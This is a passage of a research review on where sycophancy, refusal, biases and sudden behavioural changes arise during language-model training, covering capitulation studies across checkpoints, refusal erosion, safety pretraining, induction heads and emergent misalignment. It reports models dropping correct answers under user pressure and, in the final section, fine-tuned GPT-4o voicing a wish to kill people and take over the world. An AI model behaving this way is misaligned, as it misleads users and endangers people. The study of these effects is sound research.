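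This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of released checkpoints, because it kept the starting model and the prompts the same and changed only who wrote the answers.

The pairs did not appear to encourage sycophancy. Only 4 percent were conversations with several turns, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed a model giving in to a false objection. The preferred answers agreed with users 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time.

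Blank and colleagues think the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. Preference optimization moves the model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred writer from the rejected one, which can include a tendency that neither writer displays in the text. Consistent with this, six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers raised capitulation at least as much, while SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behavior didn't reduce it.

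The same explanation accounts for Tülu 3. Its preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, GPT-4-class judges chose between the answers, and capitulation fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen models rewrite the answers, capitulation more than doubled instead.

These results weaken another part of Yang and colleagues' argument. They had scored samples of training data by how strongly each example activated a sycophancy direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so Yang and colleagues concluded that SFT gave the models far more exposure to sycophancy. However, preference optimization learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and an average over the data reveals little about that difference. In their measurements,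 the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three lineages.

Their direction may also detect something other than sycophancy. Among Olmo 3's SFT datasets, a set of math word problems scored highest. Using the direction to steer the finished Olmo 3 toward sycophancy raised its sycophancy rating by only 0.8 points out of 100, well within the margin of error.

Olmo 3 therefore clearly shows preference training increasing sycophancy, but it only partly supports Sharma's explanation, because no human rater chose between the two Qwen models' answers. The developers treated the larger model's answer as the better one. Human preferences might still have had an indirect effect, since large models such as Qwen3 32B have had their own post-training. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that much SFT data comes from leading models that have already had preference training, so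 sycophancy that a model learns during SFT may have begun in another model's preference training.

### Which disagreements remain

Some of the conflict over preference training comes from using different tests on the same model. After preference training, Olmo 3's score rose by 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test but by only 3 on SycEval. Both studies found an increase in Olmo 3 and a decrease in Tülu 3, so their results differ in size but not direction.

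Blank and colleagues used 11 objections that don't include an alternative answer, while every SycEval rebuttal includes one. Suggesting an answer is so effective that a model may already give in most of the time after SFT, leaving little room for preference training to raise the rate. This explanation fits the medical questions, where Olmo 3 abandoned 87 percent of its correct answers after SFT. It fits the math questions less well, because the rate there was only 47 percent after SFT and preference training still raised it by just 7 points.

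The evidence on suggestions that come with the question is harder to reconcile. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested base models and assistants from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's guess, an irrelevant fact or examples with wrong answers. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but got wrong by following it.

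| Family | Flips by the base model | Flips by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models almost never followed a cue. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT. But Yao and colleagues tested four of the same families and found that base models flipped more often than their assistants when a user suggested an answer.

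Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible, because base models can rank sources without changing their answers. That explains why deference might exist in a model that rarely flips, but not why the same base models flipped often in one study and rarely in the other. The difference in firmness makes this harder to explain, since a less firm base model should flip more. The wider range of cues can't account for it either. Llama's base model flipped only 11 times across all seven kinds of cue, so it must have resisted nearly every guess from a user as well.

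The prompt format is a possible cause. Yao and colleagues end their prompts with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. Gupta and colleagues ask for a single letter and measure the probabilities of the letters directly after the prompt. If a base model is unlikely to write a letter next, those probabilities may not reflect its answer. Running both prompt formats on the same questions would test this.

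Measurements inside the models partly reconcile the two studies. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the base models' activations predicted whether the assistant would follow a cue. They found little beyond what the question's difficulty could explain, except when the cue was a user's guess. So base models do seem to register a user's opinion. Qwen's base model, the exception in the table, may have learned to follow cues from text written or selected by earlier Qwen assistants, which its developers used to write some of its pretraining data and to filter it.

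Studies have also found different rates of capitulation in base models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), by Rifo Genadi and others, found that base models with 3 to 4 billion weights abandoned their answers about half the time after a simple challenge, while Yao and colleagues' three base models mostly kept theirs. Smaller models may give in more easily. Yao and colleagues found that size matters little, but they tested no models below 7 billion weights. The base models may also have trained on different amounts of assistant-style text. If that explains the difference, the start of capitulation would depend on when a model first trains on such text, which developers increasingly include before SFT.

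The original disagreement about opinions is also unresolved. In Yang and colleagues' tests, all three base models sided with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time, which supports Perez's early finding over nostalgebraist's. But the models may have been predicting the user's own answer rather than agreeing with him. A typical prompt begins "Hello, my name is Mark", describes Mark's views and ends with a question and the word "Answer:". A prompt that made it clear a second person was replying would separate the two possibilities. If agreement then fell to about 50 percent, the base models would have been continuing Mark's side of the text rather than deferring to him.

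## How far do earlier stages determine the finished model?

Most language models already give in to users before post-training, but which questions a finished model gives in on depends mainly on its own SFT and preference training. Pretraining can also leave differences that standard tests don't detect. In one experiment, the last 500 million tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on how often models refused harmful requests after SFT, but affected how many of those refusals remained after the next stage.

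### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, far more than any comparable study, and 504 of the checkpoints are from pretraining. After the planted verdict on a moral story, the user replies with an opinion (such as being fairly confident that the action was acceptable), a bare challenge ("Are you sure?") or a neutral remark. The researchers then measured the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" in the model's second verdict.

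Supplying the first answer gives every checkpoint the same starting point. If each checkpoint generated its own, later checkpoints might change their answers more often only because they were less confident in them to begin with.

Their capitulation score is the extra chance that the model drops the planted answer when the user disagrees, compared with a neutral remark. Deference compares the two opinions the user might state, averaged over both planted answers:

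deference = ½ × [P("wrong" | user says "wrong") − P("wrong" | user says "acceptable")]

The Olmo 3 7B base model scored 0.42 on deference, out of a maximum of 0.5, so switching the user's opinion moved the probability of a "wrong" verdict by 84 percentage points. Its capitulation was 0.54.

These scores are averages over 240 stories, so two models could each give in on a third of the stories without any overlap. Huang and Cai therefore also made an "item map", a record of how far pressure moved each checkpoint on each story.

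### Models usually yield before post-training

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. Those steps cover about 4 billion tokens, or 4 percent of the mid-training data. Substantial amounts of instruction data enter the mix during mid-training and are a likely cause, but much of the other training text changes at the same time.

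Roughly two-fifths of the increase in capitulation came from the model dropping the planted answer less often after a neutral remark. At the end of the main pretraining stage, it had a 46 percent chance of dropping the answer after a neutral remark and about a 70 percent chance after disagreement. After 2,000 steps of mid-training, the chances were about 32 and 91 percent, so the gap between them, which measures capitulation, grew from about 24 to 59 percentage points.

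Other kinds of yielding changed at different times. Olmo 3 already followed opinions included with the question, and that score stayed at about 0.33. Its score for giving in to bare challenges was still close to zero at step 2,000 but reached 0.17 by step 4,000. Mid-training may have extended an existing habit of deferring so that it also applied after the model had given an answer.

Capitulation developed differently in other lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model with many public checkpoints, capitulated from the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai tested and showed no lasting trend over the next 52. Capitulation in Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. It was 0.10 in the base model, 0.27 after SFT and 0.30 in the finished model. Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so such text doesn't always produce early capitulation.

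Post-training can increase or decrease how much a model capitulates. Across 29 lineages, the median change in capitulation between the base and finished models was 0.11. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B capitulated less than its base model on moral stories but more on factual claims.

### Why a smaller study found little capitulation in base models

These results seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose three base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected. The two studies differ in at least five ways, some of which explain more of the apparent conflict than others.

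The two studies used different objections. Yao and colleagues found their low rates with a challenge that named no other answer, while Huang and Cai's main measure uses a stated opinion, which names one. Both studies found that bare challenges have less effect on base models. In Olmo 3 7B, "Are you sure?" by itself had barely more effect than the neutral remark. When the user in Yao and colleagues' study named another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model accepted it about half the time.

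A moral verdict in Huang and Cai's test is either "wrong" or "acceptable", so rejecting one implies the other. Most of Yao and colleagues' questions had four options, so rejecting one leaves no obvious alternative. They report an exception to their finding on a dataset of two-option questions, which suggests that the number of options matters.

Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had chosen itself. Huang and Cai planted both answers, so in many trials the model had to defend an answer it would not have given, which it might drop more easily. But on factual claims, the planted answer's correctness made little difference in the finished Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which had a deference of 0.42 when the answer was correct and 0.38 when it was incorrect. Huang and Cai don't report the same comparison for base models.

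The Olmo 3 7B base model's capitulation score was 0.54 on moral stories and 0.39 on factual claims. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored only 0.06 on the same factual claims. Llama was one of the three base models Yao and colleagues studied, so the two studies agree quite well when the model and the type of question are similar.

Yao and colleagues formatted their prompts with chat templates, while Huang and Cai mainly used plain labels. On factual claims, using a chat template lowered capitulation in the Olmo 3 7B base model but raised it from 0.06 to 0.13 in Llama. Because the effect went in opposite directions in the two models, prompt format can't explain why one study found consistently less capitulation than the other.

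Yao and colleagues also didn't test Olmo 3, the clearest example of capitulation that begins in mid-training. The claim that base models rarely capitulate is therefore reasonable for some older base models facing a bare challenge, but not for base models in general.

### The pattern across questions forms later

Huang and Cai tested how well each earlier checkpoint predicted the finished model's pattern of yielding, to find out when that pattern forms. They first had to deal with unstable answers, because models drop some planted answers even after a neutral remark, and two checkpoints may look alike only because they are unstable on the same stories.

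They therefore made two predictions of the finished model's pattern. One used only the earlier checkpoint's responses without pressure. The other also used its responses under pressure. The score is the share of the error that the extra information removed:

gain = 1 − (error with the pressure responses ÷ error without them)

The researchers measured the error on stories they had not used to fit the prediction. A gain of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure did not improve the prediction, and a gain of 1 means they made it perfect. The table shows the gains for moral stories and a stated opinion. A "sibling" is a model that started from the same base model but had different post-training.

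| Finished model | From its base model | From its own SFT version | From its own DPO version | From the best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

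The base models' responses to pressure are weak predictors of the finished models' responses. In the two Think models, which reason before answering, most of the final pattern of responses was in place after SFT. In the Instruct models and Tülu 3 8B, SFT established less than half of it and DPO established most of the rest.

The high gains from the DPO versions are partly expected, because only a short RL stage separates those versions from the finished models. Comparisons between the base, SFT and DPO versions, and between siblings, are more informative. The Olmo 3 siblings, Think and Instruct, predict each other poorly even though Instruct's training starts from Think's SFT checkpoint.

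Two assistants built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded very differently to a story whose narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Disagreement from the user raised Hermes 3's chance of changing its verdict from 12 to 94 percent. For Meta's own Instruct model, the chance rose from 49 to 60 percent.

The peanut story is an extreme case because Huang and Cai chose it for the size of the difference. The percentages also combine both planted answers, so some of Hermes 3's changes were corrections of a planted "acceptable" after the user said the action was wrong.

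During most of pretraining, there was no stable pattern that could carry over to the finished model. Within the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 lineages, the median gain from one pretraining checkpoint to the next was between 0.01 and 0.13. In post-training, the gains between neighboring checkpoints were 0.65 to 0.99 for the OLMo and Tülu 3 lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B developed a fairly stable pattern in mid-training, with a median gain of 0.60 between neighboring checkpoints, but it predicted little of the finished model's pattern.

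### Exceptions and what the base model does contribute

Models that skip SFT keep much more of the base model's pattern. Ai2 trained five versions of Olmo 3 7B with RL directly from the base model. Using all 13 of the user's pressure lines, the base model's gains were:

| RL training tasks | Gain from the base model |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 |
| Code | 0.91 |
| General tasks | 0.81 |
| A mixture | 0.58 |
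| Following instructions | 0.33 |

Models trained with RL on mathematics and code mostly gave in on the same questions as the base model, while RL on following instructions changed which questions these were much more. The gains were lower with a chat template, ranging from 0.76 for mathematics to 0.05 for instructions. What a model trains on therefore seems to matter as well as the training method.

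OLMo 2 32B is the other main exception. It went through SFT and DPO, but most of its final pattern formed during RL. In K2-Horizon 3.7B and Apertus 1.5 70B, the pattern reached half of its final form only in the finished model. The developers didn't publish checkpoints from every stage, so it isn't always possible to tell exactly when this happened.

The small gains from base models also understate what those models contribute, because the calculation deliberately removes anything predictable from responses without pressure. In three post-training routes that Huang and Cai examined in detail, the unpressured responses of some pretraining checkpoints explained 30 to 45 percent of the variation in the finished model's pattern. A base model can therefore help identify questions on which the finished model will be vulnerable, but its responses to pressure add little to that prediction.

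Base models might also contain information about the final pattern that doesn't affect their answers. Huang and Cai tested this by adding a linear readout of each model's activations to the prediction. The activations of the Olmo 3 base models reduced the error by a further 0.07 for the 7B models and 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. But activations from unrelated models also reduced it, by up to 0.03 to 0.11 depending on the finished model. The uncertainty ranges for the base models overlap or border on that range, so this is only weak evidence that the base models contain such information.

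These results are compatible with the early sycophancy direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in Olmo 3. Huang and Cai found that adding a direction to a model's activations changed how much it yielded, but didn't make the pattern of which questions it yielded on more like that of Olmo 3 Think. Removing a single direction left the pattern almost intact. A direction from early pretraining could therefore continue to control how sycophantic the model is overall, while later training determines which questions trigger sycophancy.

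Which questions a model gives in on also depends partly on how the conversation is presented. When the researchers retold the exchange as a story, either about "you" or about someone called Alex, Olmo 3 7B gave in on different questions, and the correlations with the original patterns ranged from −0.30 to 0.47. But within each format, a finished model still resembled its own DPO version much more than its sibling, so post-training makes siblings differ in all of them.

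A model's earlier checkpoint can help auditors choose what to test. Suppose an auditor has time to examine only 48 of the 240 stories and wants those on which pressure will affect Tülu 3 70B most. Huang and Cai found that a list based on the model's own DPO checkpoint would include about 43 of the right stories, compared with about 24 for a list based on a sibling and about 10 for a random list. Developers usually have the earlier checkpoint, but outside auditors often don't.

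### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Another experiment traces more of a model's behavior to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those found in people. They swapped the fine-tuning data between different base models, a method called "cross-tuning".

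Ordinary comparisons between assistants can't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, because each assistant has its own base model and its own fine-tuning data. Cross-tuning separates them by swapping the fine-tuning data between base models. A bias that comes from the fine-tuning data should follow the data to the new base model, while one that comes from pretraining should stay with the original base model. The researchers trained four combinations with three random seeds each, so they could compare both effects with the effect of chance. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

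This is compatible with Huang and Cai's results. Cross-tuning compares models with different bases as well as models with different fine-tuning. Two models with the same base can resemble each other more than they resemble an unrelated model and still give in to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai also removed the part of each pattern that was predictable from responses without pressure, which may include much of what models inherit from a shared base.

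The behaviors also differ in that a cognitive bias can appear in the answer to a single question, while capitulation requires a conversation in which the model has already answered. Ordinary pretraining text may contain many examples of flawed human judgment but fewer of a user objecting to an assistant's answer. Swapping post-training data between base models and then measuring capitulation would test this explanation, but neither study did so.

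### The last text before fine-tuning

Two models can also look alike after SFT and still respond differently to further training. The six copies of OLMo 2 1B that Lu and colleagues compared are an example. The copies branched after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and each trained on a different final text:

- educational web pages
- web pages selected by a different filter
- writing about values and how AI models should behave
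- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those answers
- mathematical web pages
- machine-written educational text

After the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, the copies refused about equally often and were about equally good at following instructions and at tests of general ability. The researchers then trained the copies with DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that mostly rewards helpfulness. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

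Since the training didn't reward refusal, all the models lost some of it. Lu and colleagues call the loss "refusal erosion":

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

The table shows results, in percentage points, for the first web branch and the safety branch, excluding test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

| Harmful prompts | Lost by web branch | Lost by safety branch | Difference |
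|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety branch refused no more than the web branch before DPO, so a higher starting refusal rate doesn't explain its advantage. About two-thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest, and the advantage on AdvBench is small.

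A similar difference appeared with RL. Lu and colleagues trained the same two SFT models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and by 6.1 points in the safety branch. Both models learned to solve about 59 percent of the problems, so a difference in how much arithmetic they learned doesn't explain the web branch's larger drop.

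The difference also appeared in Pythia 1B, where the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5 under DPO. However, the Pythia branches had different refusal rates after SFT, so their losses are harder to compare.

### Does the text have to be about safety?

Most of the other branches got little or no consistent protection. The second web branch and the mathematics branch lost refusals much as the first web branch did. The branch trained on writing about values did slightly better on AdvBench and XSTest but worse on BeaverTails. Its training text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, so copying stock phrases can't explain the safety branch's advantage.

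The effect of the machine-written educational text is harder to explain. The text protected refusals strongly on XSTest, somewhat on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After DPO, this was the only branch that Lu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from the safety branch. Safety text had the most consistent effect, but the experiment doesn't establish that only text about harm can protect refusals.

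The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same material, the safety text and the second web collection, but in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, DPO reduced refusals by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When it came first, refusals fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, much as they did in branches without any safety text. In the Hubble memorization experiments, passages inserted late in pretraining had a similar advantage.

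The researchers repeated the experiment from later checkpoints, always adding 500 million tokens, and found that the effect weakens when this final text is a tiny share of all pretraining.

| Tokens before the branch | Final text as a share of earlier training | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

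The first figure is slightly higher than in the main comparison because it includes the overlapping prompts. The result at 504 billion tokens is uncertain, since its standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points. Varying the amount of text at the earliest checkpoint gave broadly similar results. Fifty million tokens had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

If safety text must make up a certain share of training, a large model would need a lot of it. One percent of Olmo 3's main pretraining data is about 59 billion tokens, more than half the size of its mid-training stage. The experiment used models with only 1 billion weights, so the required share could differ in larger ones.

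The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability. When a classifier rated how harmful the answers were, the safety and web branches differed weakly at most. The safety text therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse, but it's less clear that it made the model's answers safer.

### When to start adding safety data

The methods for most work on this question come from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and others. Filtering out harmful pages can leave a model without the knowledge it needs to recognize danger, so they changed the pages instead. They used three main methods:

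- *Rewriting.* A language model rewrites a harmful page to keep its useful facts and explain why the behavior is dangerous.
- *Refusals.* The most harmful pages become the refusal conversations of the RefuseWeb dataset.
- *Tags.* A special token marks harmful text. It appears at random throughout the passage, with a 5 percent chance at each position, so the model learns to predict it when the text is harmful.

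The tags let a developer use the model's own recognition of harm to choose among its answers. In a generation method called SafeBeam, the model develops ten possible continuations at once, and SafeBeam discards the half in which the harmful tag is most likely to come next.

Maini and others applied these methods from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues compared this with introducing the methods after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and with training only on filtered text. The models that started late also trained only on filtered text until their safety data was introduced.

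The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers and what happened to it afterward.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on math | About 20% | 0% |
| Against automatically optimized jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

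The timing of the safety data had the clearest effect after the models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety. Such training can weaken refusals, much as DPO did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. With ordinary sampling, introducing safety data after 20 percent of pretraining protected the models best.

SafeBeam generally worked better with an immediate start, probably because the model had longer to learn which text the tag accompanied. The advantage of an early start for probes of the models' activations, noted earlier, was larger when the data included tags, which fits this explanation. But with SafeBeam, models with an earlier start refused slightly more harmless requests, while with ordinary sampling they refused slightly fewer.

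Starting early didn't seem to harm general ability.

| Start of safety data | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Most of these differences are small, but the model trained on safety data from the start answered about twice as many trivia questions as the one trained without it. The rewritten pages may have supplied facts that the filter removed from the other model's data. A safety method that adds text can therefore change a model's knowledge as well as its behavior.

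### Early start, late finish

The advantage Sam and colleagues found for early safety data doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage Lu and colleagues found for late data, because the two studies varied different things. Sam and colleagues changed when the safety data started, and in all three of their schedules it continued until the end of pretraining, so the model that started at 0 percent had both early and late safety data. Lu and colleagues' order experiment changed which data came last, and the benefit largely disappeared when ordinary web text followed the safety text.

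The studies also measured success differently. Lu and colleagues counted refusals, whether or not the answers became less harmful, while Sam and colleagues measured how often harmful prompts led to unsafe answers. A model that refuses more often but is no safer when it does answer could do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible with starting safety data fairly early and continuing it until the end of pretraining. Developers have less reason to expect lasting protection from safety data that appears early and then stops. In Lu and colleagues' small models, 500 million tokens of ordinary web text removed most of the benefit.

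## Do these behaviors appear suddenly or by degrees?

None of the five behaviors clearly passes a strict test for sudden change, though gender bias comes closest. The largest jumps in refusal and sycophancy coincide with new training data. Memorization and the internal representation of truth build up gradually when researchers average over many examples. The best-documented sudden changes during training involve more basic skills, such as copying patterns and using grammar.

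### A test for sudden change

A sudden change should meet three conditions:

- The measure covers much of its total rise or fall between closely spaced checkpoints.
- The jump remains on a continuous measure, because an all-or-nothing score such as exact match can make steady improvement look sudden.
- The jump recurs at about the same point in runs with different random seeds.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) use a formula to locate such a jump:

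break = the *t* that maximizes [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *f* is the score, *t* is the training step and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula compares the gain just after each checkpoint with the gain just before it. Suppose a model scores 10, 11, 12, 40, 68 and 70 at six evenly spaced checkpoints. At the third checkpoint, the score has just risen by 1 point and is about to rise by 28. The difference of 27 is the largest on the curve, so the third checkpoint is the break. The formula can locate a jump, but it picks a point on every curve, including smooth ones, so its result doesn't show that a jump occurred.

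A researcher who finds a jump should check whether the training data, the objective or the size of the updates changed at that moment. This matters because developers can save extra checkpoints around a planned data switch, whereas a jump under constant data could come at any time.

To test whether new data caused a jump in a behavior, researchers can train two copies of the model from the last checkpoint before the jump, one with the new data and one without. If only the copy trained on the new data shows the jump, the new data caused it.

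### Induction heads

The standard example of a sudden change while the training data stays constant is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training. They describe an induction head as working with another attention head in an earlier layer.

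1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "leys" therefore contains the information that "urs" came just before.
2. When "urs" appears again, the induction head compares it with the information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

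Induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on memorizing particular phrases. But as they formed, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th token, compared with at most 1.16 times before the increase.

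This result passes most of the test. The measure is continuous, and the change occurred in the same window in models of many sizes. Small models trained on a different dataset changed in the same way. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the jump. The evidence is weaker for the large models, which had only 15 checkpoints each. The amount of text the models had trained on also doubled during the window, though the window covers only 1 to 2 percent of a large model's run.

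To test the mechanism, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position automatically included information about the previous token, which accomplishes step 1. One-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, then learned to use earlier text much better, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. They didn't try removing the heads from their largest models.

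The change may be sudden because neither head is much use without the other. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model and found that three dimensions of its weights accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the length of the training texts, so it would take about four times as long with texts twice as long. The timing of a sudden change can therefore depend on training settings as well as on what the model has to learn.

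### Grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues found two sudden changes in BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. First, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Soon afterward, BERT's score on the grammar test BLiMP rose sharply. The loss dropped steeply over the same period, which lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Both changes appeared in all three runs and still looked sudden on continuous measures.

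To find out whether the first change caused the second, the researchers trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

training loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

When a positive λ penalized the specialization throughout training, the heads never clearly specialized, and the sharp rise in grammar scores didn't occur. Comparing finished models would not have revealed the connection, because the degree of specialization didn't correlate with ability across random seeds.

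The penalty's effect also depended on its timing. Applying it for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while. Removing it around step 6,000, during another sudden change, gave the worst results. Changing how a model trains may therefore be riskier during a transition than before it.

This is good evidence that a sudden internal change can cause a sudden change in behavior. In Olmo 3, by contrast, the harmfulness directions appear long before most refusals, which start once the training data change at SFT.

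### Sudden changes hidden in a smooth average

A smooth average can hide many sudden changes if they happen at different times. If a model learned 1,000 skills at evenly spaced times, and each took no more than 1 percent of the training run to learn, its average score would rise in almost a straight line.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden changes of this kind. They divided the loss by example and by the direction in which training moved the weights, then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction.

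The researchers trained a model with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers. In one group of examples, 97 percent were digits that required carrying a 1. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves never produced a group in which more than about half were such digits. The researchers also trained a 40-million-weight model on Wikipedia and found groups that matched particular grammatical constructions.

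These results support the claim that models learn skills at different times more strongly than the claim that they learn each one suddenly. For each direction, the researchers discarded the examples whose loss rose, about half of the total. They also counted a breakthrough as hidden if its point of greatest acceleration came after the average loss had flattened, and they set no minimum steepness.

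Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report on more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in particular contexts and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

loss(*t*) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))]

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, τ is the midpoint of the drop, and λ sets its steepness. A typical token's loss stayed high, fell over a limited period and leveled off. Its curve was similar in three independent runs. Models learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, and these separate drops added up to the usual smooth loss curve.

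A good fit to an S-shaped curve doesn't by itself prove that learning was sudden, because such a curve can be shallow. But the similar timing across runs suggests that the drops are not just noise. The size of the updates was constant after the first 10 percent of the main run, so it can't explain the later drops. A refusal rate that rises smoothly when averaged over all requests could likewise consist of many abrupt changes, each affecting one kind of request.

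### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. The effect is a useful test case because the data stay the same throughout fine-tuning, so a change in data can't explain a sudden rise in harmful answers partway through.

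Two studies from 2025 followed the effect step by step. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner and others, reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Turner's team trained a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small set of added weights, and found an abrupt change inside it. Lukas Arnold and Johannes Lörch divided the process into phases. They found that the model's style and persona changed first, while alignment changed last and made up only about 3 percent of the total shift in behavior, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

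Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the internal transition. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect sudden turns, they compared the adapter's weights *v* at a given step with those five steps earlier and later:

turn(*t*) = cosine of the angle between (*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ) and (*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ)

A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and 1 means they have reversed direction. The measure spiked at about step 200 in the first phase but not in the later ones, and the spike didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers.

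Misaligned answers increased sharply soon after training on risky advice began. But Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A cutoff like this can make a steady decline in alignment look sudden.

The rapid recovery was partly an artifact of answer length. About 40 examples of safe advice had seemed to realign the model and protect it from further risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

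Schreiber and Goldstein used a more gradual measure, an average alignment score from 0 to 10. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with versions trained on secure code for comparison, and tested about eight checkpoints per run. In one run of DeepSeek V3.1, the two versions scored about the same until step 8 of 40. The insecure version's score then fell sharply, after it had learned 93 percent of the coding task.

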